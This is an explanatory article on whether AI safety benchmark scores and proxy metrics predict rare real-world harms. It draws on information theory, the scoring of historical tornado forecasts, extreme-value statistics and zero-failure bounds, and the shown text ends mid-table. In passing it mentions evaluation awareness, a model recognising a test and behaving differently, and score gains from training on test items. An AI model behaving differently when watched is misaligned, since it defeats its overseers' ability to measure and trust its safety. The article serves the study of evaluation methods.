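# Whether evaluation scores and proxy metrics carry information about rare real-world AI harms

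## What it means for a score to be informative about a rare harm

Before releasing an AI model, a company usually runs safety evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The result is a score, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refused. Companies, regulators and customers use these scores to judge how the model will behave once millions of people have it. Some of the harms they worry about are common and mild, but the ones that matter most in a release decision, such as a death after long conversations with a chatbot, are so rare that a test of a few thousand prompts will very likely not contain one.

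If model A scores better than model B on a safety test, it is hard to say whether A will cause fewer serious incidents, partly because "fewer" can mean fewer per conversation or fewer in total. Suppose A goes badly wrong once in ten million conversations and B three times in ten million. If people hold 100 million conversations with A and 10 million with B, A will cause about ten incidents and B about three, even though A is safer per conversation.

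A *score* is any number that an evaluation gives a system before or outside the use it is meant to inform about. A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of the harm because it is cheaper to measure, available earlier or more frequent. For example, a refusal rate is a proxy for injuries. The *event* is the real-world occurrence that the score is supposed to be informative about, and people have to define it before they can count it. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an event could have occurred, measured in units such as conversations, miles or device-years. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the opportunity for harm to occur". The *base rate* is how often the event occurs per unit of exposure, without taking any score into account. In the example it is 13 incidents in 110 million conversations,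 or about 1.2 in ten million.

A score is informative about an event if learning the score should change our estimate of the event's probability. This means the score and the event are statistically dependent, and the dependence can be weak or strong.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* of an outcome Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

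I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains, on average, once X is known. It equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Take a commuter whose train is late on half of all mornings. The entropy is one bit. An app shows a warning on 80% of the late mornings and on 20% of the punctual ones, so after a warning the chance of a late train is 80%, and without one it is 20%. Either way the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The app supplies the other 0.28. (If the train were late only one morning in a hundred, the whole uncertainty would come to 0.08 bits and no app could supply more, which is one reason why measures of dependence need careful handling for rare events.)

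Mutual information can capture relations that the ordinary correlation coefficient misses, because the coefficient measures only the straight-line part of a relation. Suppose an office is 15, 20 or 25 degrees, each on a third of the days, and staff complain on all the cold days and all the hot ones. The correlation between temperature and complaints is exactly zero, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about whether staff complain on a given day. A refusal rate could similarly carry information about harm that the correlation misses, if models that refuse almost nothing and models that refuse almost everything both do harm, the second kind by turning away people who need help.

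The measure ignores the direction of the relationship. An app with its labels swapped, which is wrong 80% of the time, still provides 0.28 bits, and a safety test on which more dangerous models score higher would count as informative. The measure also ignores how serious errors are, so a missed catastrophe and a false alarm are weighted only by their probabilities. It averages over all possible scores, but someone with one particular result would find a likelihood ratio more useful, because it compares how probable that result is for an unsafe system and for an acceptable one. Finally, the measure doesn't show whether changing the score would change the harm. A firm that trains its model on the test's own questions raises the score, but may do so without reducing the harm.

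### From a score to a recorded harm

Several steps separate a test score from a recorded harm. The first is behaviour in use, meaning how often the model does the undesired thing with real people and software. Some of that behaviour leads to incidents, and people record some of those incidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the middle steps further. A hazard, which is a flaw in the system, combines with an outside environment to create a situation, which ends in a near miss or a harm event. They call both outcomes incidents, but note that as of July 2025 the field had no agreed definition of the word.

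A test score does not reliably predict a model's behaviour in use when test prompts differ from what users type (*distribution shift*), or when the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it (*evaluation awareness*). A raw score also ignores how often users make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, proposes multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had a failure rate of 2.2% on self-harm prompts and 4.9% on hateful ones, a factor of about two. After weighting, the estimates were about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries. The paper's results for violent and sexual content do not follow from its own inputs, which give about 1.5 and 9 per thousand and reverse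 the order of the two. The weighted estimate is still a rate of bad answers, not of harm, and it assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones.

It is also hard to predict incidents from a system's behaviour, because a system can do harm while working exactly as designed. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harms involving AI. She traced 89 of them at least partly to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI. Others came from misuse, failed human oversight, or what she calls integration harm. Her examples of integration harm include ShotSpotter, a gunfire detector whose alerts sent Chicago police out about 70 times a day, so that officers reached emergency callers more slowly. A test of how well the detector recognises gunshots would not have revealed this delay.

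If a score is related to recorded harm only through a model's behaviour in use, it cannot carry more information about the harm than it carries about the behaviour (the data-processing inequality). It can carry much less. Suppose a test predicts how rude a model will be in use, and behaviour in use predicts incidents because bad medical advice causes them. If rudeness and bad advice are unrelated, the score does not help predict incidents, even though it predicts behaviour and behaviour predicts incidents. A study that ties a score to behaviour in use has therefore tested only one link between the score and recorded harm, and the other links still need testing. The inequality's condition can also fail, because a score can affect harm by another route. For example, a good score may win a model more customers, and more customers mean more incidents.

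In psychological testing, *predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome that was not used to compute it, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is said to measure. Neither guarantees the other. A test may accurately measure whether a model refuses to explain lock-picking, yet fail to forecast burglaries if burglars don't need the explanation. A "safety" score that actually measures general knowledge might forecast incidents well if knowledgeable models give less dangerous advice. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) distinguishes whether a benchmark exists from whether it can validate a claim about deployment, and cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which contested definitions and minimal statistical testing were the norm.

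### What counts as one observation

A score can be informative about a rare harm at one unit of analysis but not at another. The *unit of analysis* is whatever a study counts as one observation, such as a response, a model, a device, a developer, or a period of use.

Suppose a grading program rates responses for danger from 0 to 100. Half of model A's responses get 20 and do harm at a rate of 1 per thousand, and the other half get 40 and do harm at a rate of 3 per thousand. Model B's blunter style raises its ratings, so half of its responses get 60 and half get 80, but their harm rates are also 1 and 3 per thousand. Within each model, the higher-rated responses do harm three times as often, so the ratings are useful for filtering responses. The average rating is 30 for A and 70 for B, but the two models have the same overall harm rate, so choosing A for its lower rating would not reduce harm.

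A benchmark that gives each model one score might rank ten models perfectly by their incident rates. But it wouldn't help find the dangerous conversation among a million with the same model, because all of those conversations would have the same score.

A million graded conversations with a single model provide a lot of evidence about how that model responds, but only one data point about whether models with safer scores cause fewer incidents.

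### Why the direct test is so rare

The direct test is easy to describe. Collect a number of models, and for each one find its score, its incidents and its exposure. Then fit something like

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × score

and see whether b differs from zero. The exposure term makes twice the use predict twice the incidents, so b concerns the rate. If higher scores mean safer models, b should be negative.

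No published study appears to have done this. There are few models to compare, and the correlations between their scores change depending on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. With seven models, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 in size to pass the usual 5% test, so the first figure was not strong evidence of a trade-off. Comparable scores are even scarcer than models. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tabulated which safety and responsibility benchmarks had reported results for seven leading models. Most entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had reported results for more than two benchmarks.

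The data on incidents is worse. As Hoffmann points out, outsiders generally cannot tell which model a harmful system was using, so many incidents cannot be matched to a score. Companies hold the usage records needed to measure exposure, but as OpenAI acknowledges, user privacy usually prevents them from sharing conversations with outside evaluators.

Research that combines tests and incidents does not check scores against later incidents. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, models its test tasks on 37 public incidents, which may make the tasks more realistic. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market of AI providers and assumes that the chance of an incident falls, within limits of 50% and 2%, as a provider devotes more of its portfolio to safety. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", but she argues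 from cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did harm, and such cases cannot yield a correlation coefficient without exposure figures. Her claim also concerns capability, often judged by computing power, rather than safety scores.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both groups gave them too little attention. This suggests that even direct tests of harm would tend to measure the wrong things if they were built from those lists of risks, although factors specific to the database also help explain why it contains so many scams and deepfakes.

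### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers and editors assemble the entries mostly from news stories. The database held 962 incidents built from 4,743 reports when Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded it in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports. Developers and deployers have officially responded to only 5.8% of new incidents since the editors began tracking responses.

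Yearly incident totals have risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the AI Index, reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023. The 2026 edition reported 362 for 2025.

| Year | Incidents in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 |
| 2024 | 233 |
| 2025 | 362 |

The editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the totals change a little between editions. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) present these three numbers under the heading of accelerating harm and interpret the rise as a widening gap between deployment and assurance. The numbers alone don't support that interpretation over several others. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much the systems are used, and how much harm occurs per unit of use. If use triples and everything else stays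 fixed, the count triples while the harm per unit of use stays the same. A burst of press interest can also raise the count, even if neither use nor the harm per unit of use changes.

The number of entries in the incident database is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users who had sought support. They found two entries for 2024, covering an estimated two harms, and twelve for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Six of the twelve were individual cases. Three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and these presumably account for most of the 2025 estimate. The other three were reports of safety tests, so part of the incident record consisted of test results.

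Public data may be slow to improve. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier model law both require companies to report certain serious incidents to authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither requires the authorities to publish the reports.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at a firm that insures AI systems, comes closest to estimating a rate of incidents relative to usage. It compares an index of incidents, built from database entries, lawsuits, and the account bans and content reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, with an index of usage, built from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew about 3.8-fold and usage about 19-fold, so the ratio fell by about 80%. Removing any one data series left the ratio between 11% and 31% of its starting value.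 This is decent evidence that recorded incidents grew more slowly than usage, but weaker evidence about harm, because account bans partly reflect harms that were prevented. The paper itself calls the incident index's construct validity weak and the analysis, which has three yearly data points, descriptive. The one comparison within a single company showed a much smaller change, with OpenAI's moderation actions growing 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold.

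The calculation does not use safety scores, so even a perfect version of it could not show whether model A's better result predicts fewer incidents. The same report still recommends that insurers use evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices, which makes sense only if the scores carry information about losses.

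## Tornado forecasts and the measurement of dependence when events are rare

Weather forecasters have compared predictions of rare, destructive events with outcomes since 1884, a direct test that is missing for AI models. They found early on that the most obvious way to score such predictions is badly misleading.

### Finley's forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued experimental forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he stated whether conditions in each district would be favourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He treated these statements as forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" and checked them against reports from the ground (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). He had 2,803 observations, each covering one district over one forecast period.

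| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that came true. Over the whole period it was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed to what he called a "serious fallacy". Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 28 times and wrong 72 times, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than that strategy would have.

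Gilbert then asked how many hits luck alone would produce. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random would hit about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 of them. Finley hit 28, about 15 times as many. Gilbert's "ratio of success", which forecasters now call the equitable threat score, takes the hits as a share of all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, and removes the lucky hits from both parts of the fraction:

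(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) ≈ 0.216.

The permanent optimist scores zero. So does anyone whose forecasts are unrelated to the weather, on average.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a simpler measure the same year. The *hit rate* H is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28/51 or 0.549. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of occasions without a tornado on which he forecast one, 72/2,752 or 0.026. Peirce's score is H − F, or 0.523. It is zero for a forecaster who always predicts a tornado or never does.

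Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the literature that suits rare and severe events, partly because it penalises a miss more than a false alarm. It does, but the base rate alone determines how much more. In Finley's data, one miss lowers the score as much as 54 false alarms, because there were 54 times as many quiet occasions as tornadoes. For an event that happens once in a million uses, one miss would lower the score as much as a million false alarms, regardless of how much harm each error does.

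All of these scores also depend on the record of tornadoes, which had gaps. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations, but he wrote that they were too few for the territory and that their reports were incomplete. Some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### How many bits the forecasts supplied

Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the event, gives Finley credit that accuracy does not. Before seeing a forecast, the chance of a tornado in a given district and period was 51/2,803, or 0.0182. The entropy of the event was

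−0.0182 log₂ 0.0182 − 0.9818 log₂ 0.9818 ≈ 0.105 + 0.026 = 0.131 bits.

After a "tornado" forecast, the chance rose to 28/100. An event with a probability of 0.28 has an entropy of 0.855 bits, so on these occasions the forecast made the outcome more uncertain. After a "no tornado" forecast, the chance fell to 23/2,703, or 0.0085, with an entropy of 0.071 bits. The remaining uncertainty is the average of the two, weighted by how often Finley made each forecast:

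(100/2,803) × 0.855 + (2,703/2,803) × 0.071 ≈ 0.099 bits.

The mutual information is the difference, 0.131 − 0.099, or about 0.032 bits. It is small because the entropy of the event, the most any forecast could remove, is only 0.131 bits. Dividing the mutual information by this entropy gives the *uncertainty coefficient*, the share of the uncertainty that the forecast removes. It is about 0.25 for Finley and zero for the person who always says "no tornado", because a constant forecast gives no reason to revise the estimated probability of a tornado.

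So ranking the two forecasters by accuracy put them in the wrong order. A tornado was about 33 times as likely in a district with a tornado forecast as in a district without a forecast, which would have been useful to a resident deciding whether to stay near a cellar.

Mutual information also has a weakness, because it stays the same when the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped. Two invented forecasters in Ebert and Milne's article illustrate this. Both make 511 forecasts, with five hits and six errors. Forecaster A has five false alarms and one miss, and forecaster B has one false alarm and five misses. A missed one event in six and B missed half, so Peirce's score is 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B, but the mutual information is 0.052 bits for both. The uncertainty coefficient is 0.57 for A and 0.38 for B, but it differs only because B's record contains more events and so more uncertainty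 to remove.

### The entropy ceiling and the choice of unit

The remaining uncertainty H(Y|X) cannot be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the event. This limit is very low for rare events. If an AI system causes a serious incident once in a million uses, the entropy of whether a given use causes an incident is about 0.00002 bits, so even a perfect predictor could provide no more than that per use on average.

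The ceiling depends on the unit, though. If uses are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a million uses is about 63%, and the entropy of that outcome is about 0.95 bits. The system is no more dangerous than before; the entropy is higher because the outcome now covers a million uses instead of one.

Suppose half of all models cause 0.2 incidents per million uses, the other half cause 1.8, and a safety test tells the two kinds apart without error. A customer who picks a model at random can expect 1.0 incidents per million uses, while one who uses the test to pick a safer model can expect 0.2, a fifth as many. Yet the mutual information between the test result and the outcome of a single use is only about 0.0000005 bits, an uncertainty coefficient of 2.5%. If the outcome is defined as at least one incident in the first million uses, its probability is 18% for the safer kind and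 83% for the riskier kind, and the mutual information rises to 0.33 bits out of a possible 1.00.

A figure close to zero per use is therefore no reason to discard a score when choosing between models. Increasing the unit beyond a million uses eventually stops helping, though. Over 100 million uses, the two kinds of model would cause about 20 and 180 incidents. Both would almost certainly cause at least one, so the entropy of "at least one incident" falls back to almost zero, and an analyst would have to predict the number of incidents instead.

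Tornado forecasters met the same problem when choosing how large an area a forecast should cover. Ebert and Milne call this the scope challenge. A forecast for a large region gives little information about any one place, while a forecast for a small area concerns a much rarer event and tends to produce more false alarms. In 1887 a critic named Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 by dividing the number of hits by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed. The score was 0.21 when he checked each district separately. The same forecasts and weather gave a score of 0.40 when he also counted tornadoes in neighbouring districts as hits.

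### Which measures survive as events become rarer

Some measures of forecasting skill change as an event becomes rarer, even if the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay fixed. If one AI conversation in a million were dangerous, a monitoring program with Finley's rates would catch 55% of the dangerous conversations and flag 2.6% of the harmless ones. Peirce's score would still be 0.523, because it depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Gilbert's score would be almost zero, because the monitor would raise about 48,000 false alarms for every hit. The mutual information would drop to about 0.000002 bits and the uncertainty coefficient to 0.09. The information per event, which is the mutual information divided by the base rate, is steadier, at 1.8 bits per tornado in Finley's record and 1.9 bits per dangerous conversation here.

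Weather services more often face a different situation, in which they raise the threshold that defines the event. Rain above 20 mm is rarer than rain above 5 mm, and forecasters who warn of it correspondingly less often usually catch a smaller share. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, studied this with 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, an observatory in Scotland. They assumed that for small base rates p the hit rate behaves like

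H ≈ κ p^δ,

where κ is a constant and δ sets how quickly the hit rate falls. Random forecasts have δ = 1, so when the event becomes ten times rarer, their hit rate also falls by a factor of ten. The Met Office's forecasts had δ of about 0.21, which means a fall of roughly 38%. A naive method that simply predicted the same rain as in the previous six hours had δ of about 0.48, a fall of two thirds.

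Most familiar scores stop showing these differences as p shrinks. Accuracy goes to one for all three methods, including the random one. Gilbert's score, Peirce's score and the uncertainty coefficient go to zero for all three. Those three scores decline for any method whose hit rate eventually goes to zero, so their decline doesn't show that nobody can forecast extreme rain.

The *odds ratio* behaves differently. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of a tornado were 28/72 when Finley had forecast one and 23/2,680 when he had not, and the odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 45. (CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, wrongly describes this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, when 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false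 alarms.) As events become rarer, the odds ratio grows without limit for any method whose hit rate falls more slowly than that of random forecasts. It can thus show that a method beats chance, but its limit is the same whether the method does so barely or easily.

#### Tail dependence

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large floods, losses and storms, addresses the problem directly. Let X be a continuous score and Y the severity of the outcome. The *tail dependence coefficient* is

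χ = lim P(Y is in its top fraction p | X is in its top fraction p) as p → 0.

Suppose a program rates conversations for danger, and reviewers later grade the harm. Some share of the conversations in the top 1% for rated danger will also be in the top 1% for harm. The limit of this share as the cutoff narrows to the top 0.1%, the top 0.01% and so on is called χ. The rating and the harm are *asymptotically dependent* if χ is positive and *asymptotically independent* if χ is zero. Two quantities can be asymptotically independent even if they move together closely in ordinary cases. For example, two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve) with a correlation of 0.9 have χ = 0.

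A correlation across everyday outcomes therefore cannot show that a score still predicts the worst ones. A single table like Finley's cannot show this either, because χ is a limit over ever higher thresholds and his table has only one threshold.

Calling all asymptotically independent pairs equally useless would be too harsh, since a χ of zero covers both the 0.9 correlation and no relation at all. A second coefficient, written χ̄, separates them. It is 0.9 for the correlated pair and zero for the unrelated one. Stephenson and colleagues turned it into a forecast score, the *extreme dependency score*:

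EDS = 2 log p / log(pH) − 1.

The extreme dependency score is zero for random forecasts issued as often as the events occur, and one for perfect forecasts. As events become rarer, it approaches a value that depends on δ. At Eskdalemuir it levelled off at thresholds below 5 mm, at about 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.35 for the naive method. For Finley's tornado forecasts it is 0.74.

The formula contains no false alarms, as its inventors acknowledged. A forecaster who shouted "tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have H = 1 and an EDS of exactly one, the same as a perfect forecaster. The score also changes with the base rate when skill does not: with Finley's hit rate of 0.549, an event that occurs once in ten thousand periods gives 0.88. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, criticise it on both counts, as too easy to manipulate and dependent on the base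 rate. They find that a later symmetric version depends on the base rate too. Their replacement, the *extremal dependence index*, uses the false-alarm rate in place of the base rate:

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

For Finley, log F is −3.64 and log H is −0.60 (in natural logarithms), so the index is −3.04 / −4.24, or about 0.72. A forecaster who says "tornado" at random on 99% of occasions has equal hit and false-alarm rates and so scores zero on this index, whereas the earlier score would be 0.995.

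| Measure | Finley | Limit for better-than-chance forecasts as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 1 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0 |
| Uncertainty coefficient | 0.25 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | 45.3 | infinity |
| Extreme dependency score | 0.74 | a constant that depends on δ |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.72 | the same constant |

The limits hold if the hit rate falls to zero more slowly than it would for random forecasts, and if the number of warnings stays roughly proportional to the number of events.

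A warning system can score well on the index and still be impractical. The imaginary monitor with 48,000 false alarms per hit would also have an index of 0.72. Calculating the index also requires a false-alarm rate, and therefore a count of the occasions when nothing happened, which outsiders rarely have for AI systems.

The choice among these measures can change which method ranks best, as Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021) found when they compared methods of predicting extreme flows on the Danube in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*. They wanted a measure that would score a "crying wolf" method, which always predicts an extreme, the same as an "always optimistic" one, which never does. Their basic version divides the number of errors by the number of occasions when an extreme either happened or was predicted. As extremes become rarer,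 both trivial methods approach the worst value, one, but so does every asymptotically independent method, including the useful ones. To tell those methods apart, they consider only occasions when both the prediction and the outcome passed a lower threshold.

### Estimating dependence from a handful of events

All of these formulas use probabilities, but analysts have only counts, so they usually treat the observed shares as the true probabilities. Statisticians call the result the *plug-in* estimate. For mutual information, this estimate is too high on average. When two things are unrelated, their true mutual information is zero, but a finite sample almost always shows some association by chance, which makes the estimate positive. Since the estimate can't be negative, no errors in the other direction offset this.

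With 2,803 forecasts and a two-by-two table, the bias is minor. A standard approximation, 1 / (2n ln 2), puts it at about 0.0003 bits, against an estimate of 0.032. With few observations, the bias can make up the whole estimate. Suppose one of twenty AI models has had a serious incident, and the models' safety scores are pure noise. If an analyst splits the models into a better-scoring ten and a worse-scoring ten, the plug-in estimate is 0.05 bits, whichever half contains the incident. If the analyst instead keeps all twenty scores separate, and they are all distinct, each score is paired with exactly one outcome. The estimate then equals the entire entropy of 0.29 bits, as if the scores removed all uncertainty about the outcomes.

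McAllester and Stratos showed in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that a guaranteed lower bound, a number that the true mutual information almost certainly exceeds, cannot be large if it has to hold for every possible distribution. With N samples, the bound can grow at most in proportion to the logarithm of N. The reason is easiest to see with entropy. A thousand readings with no repeats could easily have come from a million equally likely values, whose entropy is about 20 bits, or from vastly more. An analyst who sees only the sample cannot rule out a million values, so cannot safely claim more than about 20 bits. The theorem matters most for measuring the information between two complex objects, such as a model's full transcripts in testing and in use. For a yes-or-no harm, the mutual information is at most one bit anyway, and the shortage of events is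 usually the greater obstacle.

That shortage shows up clearly in the error of Finley's odds ratio. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, works with its natural logarithm, which has a standard error of

√(1/28 + 1/72 + 1/23 + 1/2,680) ≈ 0.31.

The 23 misses and 28 hits account for most of this sum, and the 2,680 correct negatives for less than half a percent. Ten times as many correct negatives would have left the standard error almost unchanged. Stephenson calculates that the 2,803 forecasts amount to only 10.7 "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence. A 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 25 to 82, so the forecasts clearly had skill, but the precise amount is uncertain.

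Twenty AI models offer far less evidence. If only one of them has had an incident and it has the worst safety score, the match could easily be luck, since it would happen 1 time in 20 even if scores were unrelated to incidents. No result with only one affected model could be stronger evidence of a link. With the same twenty models and scores, if two models have had incidents and they are the two with the worst scores, luck would produce this 1 time in 190. For five affected models with the five worst scores, it would be 1 time in 15,504, because there are 15,504 ways to choose five models out of twenty.

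Even the last figure is valid only if every model was equally likely to have an incident, apart from any effect of the score. But heavily used models have more opportunities for an incident, and models from the same developer may share a flaw. If they do, five incidents are closer to one or two independent ones.

Analysts can find more events by pooling records, but CAWCR warns that pooling can mask variation. Pooled across all months, 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts came true. In May, 8 out of 10 came true for the eight-hour periods and 3 out of 22 for the sixteen-hour periods.

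Another option is to learn from less extreme events. CAWCR describes a method by Christopher Ferro that estimates κ and δ from moderately rare events, then uses H ≈ κ p^δ to predict the hit rate for much rarer ones. A looser definition of "moderately rare" brings in more data but makes the formula less accurate. The method also depends on extreme events arising in much the same way as moderate ones, which is far from certain even for rain. Stephenson and colleagues point out that extreme rain often comes from storms that forecasters can in principle predict, while light rain often falls almost at random.

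### From tornadoes to damage

Finley forecast tornadoes, but the people in his districts cared about the destruction. The data-processing inequality covers this kind of gap, and it can be stated exactly. Write S for the score, B for the behaviour in between and Y for the harm. If S provides no further information about Y once B is known, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;B) and I(S;Y) ≤ I(B;Y).

The second part follows from writing the information that S and B together carry about Y as two sums. One is I(B;Y) plus whatever S adds once B is known, which is zero by assumption. The other is I(S;Y) plus whatever B adds once S is known, which cannot be negative. I(S;Y) is therefore at most I(B;Y). Swapping S and Y in this argument gives the first part.

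Suppose that only tornadoes destroy houses and that each tornado has a one-in-ten chance of destroying one. The chance of a destroyed house is then 2.8% after a "tornado" forecast and about 0.09% after a "no tornado" forecast. Finley's forecasts supplied 0.032 bits of information about tornadoes but would supply only 0.003 bits about destroyed houses. Part of the drop comes from the lower entropy of the rarer event. The uncertainty coefficient also falls, from 0.25 to 0.16, because the forecasts contain no information about which tornadoes will destroy a house. With an AI model, chance or the user's circumstances may similarly determine which bad answers hurt someone.

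The inequality depends on the forecast being linked to harm only through whether a tornado occurs. Ebert and Milne recount that Adolphus Greely, the head of the Signal Corps, wrote in 1887 that announcing a tornado for a whole state or county, even with certainty, would eventually do more harm than the tornado, whose path covers only a tiny part of the area. For many years US forecasts avoided the word "tornado". If Greely was right about the panic such announcements would cause, a forecast could cause harm on a day with no tornado, and it would still give information about the harm even after we knew whether a tornado had occurred.

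## What a safety benchmark with no failures proves

Finley's record contained 51 tornadoes, so his critics could count hits and misses. A safety benchmark often provides less information, because a well-trained model may pass every item. AdvBench, a popular benchmark, consists of instructions to do something harmful, such as explaining how to commit identity theft. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it as a set of 500 instructions, although later users count 520. If a model refuses all 520, that doesn't prove it never gives a harmful answer, but it makes a high failure rate implausible.

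### The rule of three

Let p be the share of such instructions on which the model fails, and assume for now that the 520 are an independent random sample. The chance that the model passes n in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could be before a clean result became surprising, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520 the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

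The 0.57% figure is a 95% upper bound, which means that the method used to calculate it gives a bound below a model's true failure rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model fails on fewer than 0.57% of instructions. That probability would also depend on what we knew before the test.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 50 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above about 6%. Drug companies also use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that appeared only after approval. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect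 look more common than it is, because the rule gives the highest rate compatible with the data, and the real rate may be far lower.

Still, one in 174 is a weak guarantee for a product with millions of users. If they sent a million such instructions, the bound would allow about 5,700 harmful answers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that society should decide how low the rate ought to be, and cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that limit, a record with no such failures would need to cover about three billion flight hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight, so nobody could establish it by observation alone.

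The rule also assumes that testers choose the number of prompts in advance and know what counts as a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. It bounds the chance that the next output contains a failure substantively different from any seen so far, and the bound remains valid even if testers check it after every output to decide whether to continue.

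### How much a clean result should change our minds

An upper bound doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours one view of the model over another. For that we need a likelihood ratio, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates for benchmarks of different sizes. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which fails at rate p_u, with an acceptable one, which fails at a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is

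[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

To update on the result, multiply the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of one changes nothing, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. (Kaur calls p_u and p_s harm rates, but they are shares of test prompts that produce an output the grader marks as harmful.)

Suppose the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable model once in 2,000. The unsafe model would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and the acceptable model 77.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44% if it passes every prompt. The same test is much more useful at higher failure rates.

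| Failure rates, unsafe and acceptable | Chance that the unsafe model passes all 520 | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
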